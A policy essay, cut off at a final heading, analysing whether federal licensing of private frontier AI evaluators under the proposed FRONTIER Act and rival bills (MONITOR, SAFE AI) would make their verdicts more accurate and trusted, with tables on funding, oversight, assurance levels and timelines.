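# Would Federal Licensing Make Frontier AI Evaluators More Credible?

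## Who tests frontier AI, and what makes a verdict credible

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Before releasing one, the developer usually tests whether it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it behaves as intended. In the United States, a few private organisations and a small federal office also test some of these models. Members of Congress have proposed federal licences for the private testers. People disagree about whether a licence would make those testers more credible, and the evidence is indirect because no such licence exists yet.

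Definitions of frontier AI differ. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, arguing that capability tracks risk more closely than computing power or spending. The bills use computing power, which gives lawyers a number to apply. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning.

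### Why bring in outsiders

The main reason to have outsiders test a model is that its developer has a conflict of interest. The developer knows the model better than anyone else does, but it also wants to sell the model it is judging. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also worry about groupthink, which can happen without any bad motive. Outside testing by the British and American government institutes has found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

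Publishing more would help only so far, because some of the relevant detail is a trade secret and some would be useful to attackers. Readers also can't tell whether a developer's own safety report softens or omits a bad result. Fathom, a group that promotes the licensing of private evaluators, complained in a June 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom has a stake in that argument, but the complaint is hard to dispute.

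Independence doesn't make measurement easier, and an honest outside evaluator with a bad test can still get a wrong answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside evaluators could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still notoriously hard to build a test that reliably measures what it is meant to measure.

### Evaluation and audit

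Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. Auditing means checking a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. To evaluate a model's hacking ability, a tester gives it a set of break-in problems and counts how many it solves. An auditor checks whether the company ran the hacking tests it described, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether a bad score would have stopped the launch. This requires internal logs and interviews with staff. Here, "evaluator" means anyone who does either job, and many do some of both.

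The difference matters because a correct evaluation can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to take a sound finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. A developer has many models at any time, including internal ones and versions for particular customers, so its flagship product may test well while it also has a riskier system that no outsider has seen. The developer can also change a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window is connected to software that carries out long chains of actions. And safeguards on the public product give little protection if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without them.

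### How things stand in December 2026

No federal law requires developers to let outsiders test frontier models, and none licenses the testers. Developers test their own models. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISSI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until autumn 2026), also tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, listed in the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI*. An executive order in June told agencies to set up another scheme, in which developers may submit models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes this scheme as voluntary. Six companies have also agreed, under a White House accord, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December,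 as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls that accord voluntary too. A developer could withdraw from any of these arrangements without breaking a law, though it might lose goodwill.

Private evaluation was limited when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers had a large say over when and what they tested and what they could publish. Each test covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

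### Accuracy and acceptance

Credibility has two parts, accuracy and acceptance. Accuracy means that the evaluator can find serious problems and reports the ones it finds. Acceptance means that people, including those of opposing parties, believe the verdict.

A verdict's accuracy and its credibility are separate. Suppose a developer pays a competent firm to test a harmless model, and the firm truthfully reports that it found nothing. Critics dismiss the report because the developer paid for it, and few people accept the verdict. Now suppose a respected university laboratory spends a week testing a dangerous model, misses the danger, and reports that it found nothing. People trust the laboratory, so they stop worrying about the model. The laboratory's mistake does more harm than the firm's bad reputation, because people act on a verdict they believe.

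Financial auditing has a milder but permanent version of the same problem. Brundage and colleagues note an "expectations gap" in which the public thinks a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Federal licensing of AI evaluators could widen that kind of gap if it raised trust faster than it raised the quality of their work.

### Four choices behind the word "independent"

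Arguments about who should check AI often come down to a label, such as "independent", "industry-funded" or "government". The labels run together four choices that a lawmaker could make separately:

- who pays the evaluator;
- who picks it for a particular job;
- who decides that it is qualified to do such jobs at all;
- who checks its work afterwards.

Each choice guards against a different failure. An evaluator whose income comes from one large client has a reason to keep that client happy. A developer that can pick its own evaluator can go evaluator shopping, choosing whoever seems most likely to give a favourable verdict. If evaluators don't have to show they are qualified, anybody can sell a certificate. And unless someone does back-checks, which are independent re-inspections of a sample of cases, outsiders can't tell a careless evaluator from a careful one.

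| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator? | Who picks it? | Who decides it is qualified? | Who checks its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private evaluator | Most likely the developer, unless the law provides otherwise | The developer, from among licence holders | The licensor, a federal official | The licensor, who can order a repeat assessment or revoke the licence |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency | The agency, when it hires | Congress, courts and inspectors general, mostly after the fact |
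| Industry body | The developers jointly, through dues | The body, or the developer under the body's rules | The body | The body; a federal agency too, if the body has legal power over its members |
| Voluntary audit | The developer, a donor or the evaluator itself | The developer | The developer, in effect | Nobody, unless the evaluator publishes enough for others to repeat the work |

Real schemes mix these typical cases. In financial auditing, private firms do the audits while public authorities set the rules and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want much the same for AI, with private auditors overseen by a public "auditor of auditors". They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the audits directly, and they would rather not have one institution hold all the oversight power.

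Government testing doesn't settle all four choices either. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for advanced cyber capability and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centres assess the models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

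The licensed private evaluators in the table could still depend on industry funding, though people often talk as if a licence were the alternative to it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to "retain" a licensed evaluator, which normally means hiring and paying one, and its section on licensed evaluators doesn't assign the cost to anyone else. The bill does require independence from the AI industry and disclosure of funding, but a developer could still pay the evaluator that judges it, as companies pay their financial auditors. In that case, licensing would give a federal official the power to shut the evaluator out of the market, but the developer would still be the evaluator's client.

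### Licensing evaluators and licensing models

"Licensing" in this debate can mean licensing evaluators, so that only approved bodies may do the required assessments, or licensing models, so that each model needs approval before its release. A government could license evaluators without licensing models, just as a state can license accountants without approving the accounts they sign.

The bills before Congress differ in how they combine licensing models with licensing evaluators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would license models and also rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), the bills' name for licensed private evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would rely on IVOs but would not generally require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies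 and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. A person can therefore favour licensing evaluators and oppose licensing models, or the reverse.

Hashim and colleagues also say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, submitting a model to the government is less optional in practice than in law.

### How much an audit can establish

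The developer largely determines how accurate any evaluator can be by deciding what the evaluator may see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues turn this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

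| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring holes in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore | Trouble in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
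| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, freedom to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

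AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's own statements. At AAL-1 the auditor relies on them heavily. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is useful but reveals very little about the rest of the company. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers are using. Audits at both levels can catch errors, but they are not much use against a company that sets out to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the paper's proposed uses for it include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

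When the paper came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was the only level in use, and its use had only just begun. The paper cites a review by the evaluator METR of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. It expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of 2026 given some investment, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing, though the paper also lists what each level would miss.

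A licence alone does not raise an audit's level on this scale. A licensed evaluator with three weeks and only a customer's access to the model is still doing AAL-1 work. A law that forces developers to open their records and make staff available, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers, could raise the level. But from AAL-3 upwards, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, so a licensed evaluator paid by the developer could reach AAL-2 at most.

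## Private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department, as the bills propose them

Three Republicans and three Democrats in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte of California led for the Republicans and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts for the Democrats. The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to license the private evaluators (IVOs) that the biggest developers would have to hire.

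The bill sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the past three years. A "large" frontier developer has both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only very large developers would need a licensed evaluator. Large ones would need a lighter yearly audit. Smaller developers of frontier models would only have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

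### Getting a licence and losing it

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also have to name any subcontractors and give the staff's technical qualifications. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term for the post, so whoever held it would answer to the administration in office.

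To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because an evaluator can only recommend changes and the developer decides whether to make them. In practice, the wording would leave the Under Secretary a lot of discretion.

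"Acceptable" also has an unusual meaning here. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits and sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on the simplest reading the model passes. A colleague who agreed about the danger but expected only $5 billion of benefits would have to fail it. Hacking and bioweapons tests cannot settle that disagreement about benefits. Members of the public who read that the risk is "acceptable" may well think the model is safe.

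The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Evaluators would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for independence. But the bill doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from AI companies, or set a waiting period for staff who used to work at one. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects former engineers from the major AI companies to help set up the new evaluators. A strict definition of independence could exclude many of the most knowledgeable people.

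The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of these:

- the evaluator's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the evaluator departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- it lost its independence from the industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it neglected its duties under the Act;
- a model it had verified turned out to fall short of the standard.

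Under an exception to the last one, the evaluator keeps its licence if it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer failed to make it. That gives evaluators a good reason to report problems in writing, and is probably the bill's best protection for accuracy.

It only works, though, if somebody discovers that a verified model fell short. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but nothing in the text requires this. The Under Secretary may also tell the developer to obtain the assessment, in which case the developer might choose the second evaluator too.

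Losing the licence is also nearly the only penalty an evaluator would face under the bill. Developers would pay the fines for breaking the rules on licensed assessments. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the licensed evaluator that had assessed it, except over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

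### Who picks the evaluator and who pays it

King reads the July text as letting a developer hire a licensed evaluator "of its choice". The bill sets no minimum contract length and does not require developers to change evaluators after a set number of years, so a developer that received a harsh report could hire a different evaluator for the next one. Licensing would limit which evaluators developers could choose from, but they could still shop for a lenient one.

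The bill's payment rules are looser for the licensed evaluator than for the unlicensed auditor. For the yearly audit, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. The section on licensed evaluators has no such clause. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation, and the evaluator's lead partner would have to certify in each report that the evaluator was free of conflicts as the regulations define them. Still, it is odd for the bill to give the less important check the firmer protection. This may be an oversight, which Congress could fix by adding one sentence.

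### Access, reports and what the public sees

A very large developer would have to give its evaluator timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose only security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The evaluator would have to describe any serious limit on its access in the report.

The evaluator would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to bargain over the wording before the government sees it, although an evaluator could still show its client a draft. The evaluations would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

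If an evaluator concluded that new information overturned an earlier finding, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

The public would see only a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report, which the developer would have to publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer could redact material for reasons including trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and its own methods of preventing risk, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal or state law officers could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad.

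But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, not the supplementary ones or the evaluator's later opinion on whether the developer's fixes are good enough. The bill also exempts the evaluators' reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests. A reader could learn in January that the evaluator had found serious weaknesses, and then have no official way to find out until at least the next regular report whether the evaluator thought the developer had dealt with them.

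### What follows a bad report

After each report the developer would have 14 days to tell the evaluator what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The evaluator would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive the opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of the report.

As the text stands, the developer doesn't have to carry out the recommendations. It could publish a highly critical report, respond to the government and keep selling the model. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, refusing access, missing a filing or misrepresenting the findings, but not for ignoring a recommended fix. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so regulation might close some of this gap.

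The exception is when an evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluator would then have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, first under a provisional order that normally lasts no more than 45 days and then under a renewable 90-day final order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. The Secretary would not have to act, however. A model can also have inadequate safeguards for years without posing an *imminent* catastrophic risk, so I expect most bad reports would fall outside this power.

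### The separate yearly audit

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, while the licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. King compares the audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see that the student answered the prompt, which is much easier than judging the argument. Very large developers would need both the audit and the licensed evaluation.

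| | Licensed assessment | Yearly compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Very large developers | Large and very large developers |
| Who does it | A licensed evaluator | Any third party with demonstrated competence |
| What it judges | Whether safeguards are adequate | Whether the developer followed its own framework |
| Minimum frequency | Every six months | Every year |
| Who gets the report first | The developer and the Under Secretary together | The developer |
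| Limits on access | Narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules | The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and insist on review at its offices |
| Rules on payment | Left to regulation | No financial interest in each other; no fee that depends on the result |

A company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but no outsider would have to judge whether a middle-tier company's framework was adequate for its particular models.

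### From enactment to the first report

Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027, and take a developer that already counted as very large. The licensing rules would be due 180 days later, on 30 June 2027. The developer would then have a year to hire an evaluator, counted from the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a new client. If the six-month reporting period runs from the hiring date, the dates work out like this:

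| Step | Everyone moves quickly | Developer takes the full year | First licence also comes a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing rules | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| First licence | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2028 |
| Developer hires an evaluator | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2028 | 30 June 2029 |
| First report due | 30 December 2027 | 30 December 2028 | 30 December 2029 |
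| Public copy due | 29 January 2028 | 29 January 2029 | 29 January 2030 |

The first report could arrive sooner than the table shows, because the bill sets no minimum time for any step. The bill also sets no latest date, because it gives the Under Secretary a deadline for writing the rules but not for issuing the first licence. Even if the Under Secretary issued a licence on the day the rules came out, the law could not require a report until almost two years after enactment.

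The unlicensed audit would start earlier. The developer would have to publish its framework and hire an auditor by 1 January 2028. For a year or more, this less demanding audit might be the only compulsory check.

### The June draft and the November revision

The licensing plan first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the same two sponsors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release on 4 June. The draft was nearly 300 pages long and dealt with much more than evaluators. Among its other provisions, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a voluntary federal programme for testing models and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

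The draft also differed from the July bill on licensing. King says it gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, a place in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. The July bill gives CAISI no such role and puts the new Under Secretary in charge of licences. The draft also set a different revenue threshold for large developers, $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the news site ArcaMax.

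Most of the dispute was about preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws.

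The sponsors narrowed the clause in July to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws concerned. King reports that Bullock then called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". But the new clause had no expiry date, whereas the one in the draft ran for three years. It also had no delayed start, so states would have lost their power over outside audits on the day of enactment, possibly years before the first licensed evaluator reported.

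That would also have blocked state licensing. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would originally have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. FRONTIER offers developers no such protection.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and still relies on licensed evaluators. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the earlier version, is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

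### Licensed evaluators in a system of model approval

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called in September for a law requiring AI companies to accept independent monitors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wanted "truly independent monitors" who would work within the companies, evaluate the risks and report them. His MONITOR Act, which combines licensed evaluators with approval of each advanced model, followed around the start of December.

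Requiring approval for release changes the consequences of an evaluator's mistake. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer can release a model despite a bad report unless the Secretary issues an emergency order. Where release depends on approval, a wrongly favourable report could help a dangerous model onto the market, and a wrongly unfavourable one could delay a harmless product while competitors sell theirs. The power to refuse approval addresses the complaint that developers can ignore their evaluators. It also makes a favourable report worth much more money to the developer, so the rules on who picks and pays the evaluator would matter even more than under FRONTIER.

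### Arguments over the text

Supporters mostly like the bill's flexibility. King argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, while licensed specialists can change their methods as the models change. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, likewise said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can.

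Critics usually object that flexibility leaves too much to the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards. The July bill would partly do this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for both frameworks and assessments. But each developer would still write its own framework, and a private evaluator would decide whether it was adequate. That probably won't satisfy people who want the government to decide how much risk is tolerable.

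Supporters also expect competition to improve the evaluators' work. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom favours combining competing evaluators with revocable licences. King adds that no developer would want an evaluator known for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

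A developer may also want an evaluator that doesn't ask awkward questions, and competition for its business would reward that too. King answers that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of an evaluator that did biased or shoddy work. This safeguard depends on the department noticing such work and being willing to revoke a licence when few other evaluators could take over. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed evaluators and their independence.

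Private evaluators may have too few customers to support much of a market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar plan and counts roughly five frontier developers. It suggests that at that scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. King argues that private evaluators could draw on the best people from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes around the world. Both could be right, in which case Congress would be trading some independence for expertise by choosing private evaluators.

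Another objection, which ARI makes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because the July bill creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. But hiding records from an evaluator doesn't count as such an incident, the Under Secretary wouldn't have to read reports from the public, and the bill doesn't protect people who send them from being fired. Evaluators depend heavily on what staff are willing to tell them, so these gaps could make evaluators' reports less accurate.

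Even King, who wants the House to pass the bill, thinks the thresholds need work. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on research before it sold anything and still escape both the licensed assessment and the yearly audit because it had no revenue. King would count a developer as very large if it passed either threshold. King also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for frontier models but never lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency gains when setting that threshold, and if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the sensible response would be to lower it.

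## Government evaluators, industry bodies and voluntary audits, as proposed

Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, federally licensed private firms would examine the developers. The alternatives differ in who examines them and how much legal force the arrangement has. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, would put federal evaluators inside the companies. The June executive order already offers government testing to developers that want it. Several people have proposed an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a similar body without that supervision. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

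The table compares government evaluators, industry bodies and voluntary audits on the same questions. Its column on a supervised industry body follows the most detailed design so far, published in July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act draft | June executive order | Supervised industry body | Companies' planned authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
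| Who pays? | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges developers | Taxpayers | Sellers of computing power, through a levy | Presumably the AI companies | The developer |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The government | The government, if the developer takes part | The body, from its own staff | Probably the developer, from a certified list | The developer |
| Who decides it is qualified? | The government, when it hires | The government, when it hires | The body | The body | The developer, in effect |
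| Who checks its work? | Congress, courts and inspectors general | Nobody outside the government | A federal agency, then the courts | No government agency | Nobody in particular |
| What can it see? | Models before internal or public use, from inside the company | A model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Everything from training data to use after release | Unclear | Whatever the developer allows |
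| What follows a bad result? | The Commerce Secretary can block release | No legal duty to hold the model back | No release; possible fines or suspension | Unclear | No penalty |

### Federal evaluators inside the companies

SAFE stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so the details may well change.

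According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or offered it to customers. The rule on internal use matters because a developer's most capable system is often not yet available to the public. With FRONTIER's six-monthly reports, a company's staff might use a new model for months before an evaluator reported on it, whereas a SAFE evaluator would test the model before staff began using it.

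Models would also have to meet federal safety standards. These would make verdicts comparable, whereas under FRONTIER two companies could pass under quite different frameworks. But if the standards were badly written, every developer would be misjudged at once.

A bad evaluation result would carry more weight here than under the July FRONTIER text, because the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous without having to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations. But the Secretary, a political appointee, would not be required to block a release and could allow one even if the model failed its evaluation.

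SAFE goes well beyond testing. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISSI could make developers set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators could not verify any of this by testing a finished model for three weeks. To check a limit on training resources, they would need to find training runs that the company had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues expect this only from audits at their third level (AAL-3) and above. So the draft makes sense only if its evaluators get continuous access and have the skill to use it.

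The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would give a company a selfish reason to want its resident evaluator to find faults early. It may also make the company's lawyers wary of what engineers put in writing.

The sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" when they announced the outline, but did not explain who would pay the evaluators or inspect their work. If the usual arrangements for federal employees applied, nobody would routinely repeat a sample of the tests. The government would also set the standard, test against it and rule on the outcome. Mingyan Liu's complaint about the June executive order, that nobody outside can catch a mistake, would also apply to SAFE unless Congress assigned re-testing to somebody else.

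Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, they would start on 1 July 2028. FRONTIER's first licensed report could be due before or after that date, so SAFE is not clearly slower, and the new office would need much of the 18 months to recruit. The problem is that, during those months, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify one.

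SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties, although Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Jacobs presents it as a way to stop the industry from policing itself. Maloy emphasizes clear rules, outside review, and Utah's freedom to add its own safeguards. The draft fits both descriptions, which may help it win support from people who would not trust each other's reasons for backing it.

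### Government testing that a developer can decline

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, set up the voluntary scheme in which a developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. CAISI's separate agreements with five developers work similarly. A developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator under either arrangement, because the government is the only one. But developers can decline to take part, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

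The order's window of up to 30 days is also long enough only for the lowest level of audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Government testers have classified knowledge of how real attackers work, which private testers usually lack. That should make them better at judging whether a model would help a hostile state break into a power grid. Their advantage is less clear in judging whether a company runs its safety team properly, which a month with a model would not show them.

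The public can't easily tell what passing means. The standard for advanced cyber capability is classified, and in September a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full list of the tests would help developers train for them and attackers learn from them, but it leaves people who distrust the administration with only its word to rely on.

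The order doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that tests badly, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a company. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. A developer that knows this may treat the government's verdict as binding, even though it has no published rule to follow and no obvious procedure for appeal.

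### What adequate public testing would take

CAISI, as the office was then called, had a $15 million appropriation in June, according to a question-and-answer sheet on the Great American AI Act from Trahan's office (2026). The draft act would have raised that to $100 million and let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, allows.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine audit regimes from other industries and concludes that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. The paper proposes that public bodies run the safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, while private auditors under public oversight handle security, corporate governance and the tests that need only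 a customer's access.

Pay is the hardest part. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. On that figure CAISI's whole budget would have bought 15 engineers and no computers. Not everybody in a testing office is a top engineer, so a lower average is fairer, but the gap stays large:

| Average yearly cost per employee | Staff on $15 million | Staff on $100 million | Cost of 200 staff |
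|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 60 | 400 | $50 million |
| $500,000 | 30 | 200 | $100 million |
| $1 million | 15 | 100 | $200 million |

These figures are illustrative and cover all costs per employee, including computing. They suggest that an office of the size Stein and colleagues have in mind would need a budget on the order of $100 million, not $15 million. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million dollars a year for a high-level audit also suggests a larger budget. At $5 million each, auditing five frontier developers would cost $25 million a year, which is more than CAISI had for all its work.

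This is very little money next to the industry's own spending. Five developers at FRONTIER's threshold of $10 billion over three years would together spend nearly $17 billion a year, and a 0.6% levy on that spending would raise $100 million a year. The obstacles are political, because Congress would have to vote for the money or authorise the levy, and then let some civil servants earn far more than their colleagues.

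Thomas thinks Congress won't give a regulator market salaries, industry funding and freedom from slow rulemaking procedures, though in theory it could. Thomas argues that Congress has never done so, and that it creates industry bodies when it wants those features. That argument is too strong about pay and funding. Congress lets the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set its own pay scale and fund itself with fees from the banks, though its salaries are nowhere near $1 million. A federal office on that model could probably hire good evaluators, but it would still struggle to hire the people whom the developers most want to keep.

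### The idea of a FINRA for AI

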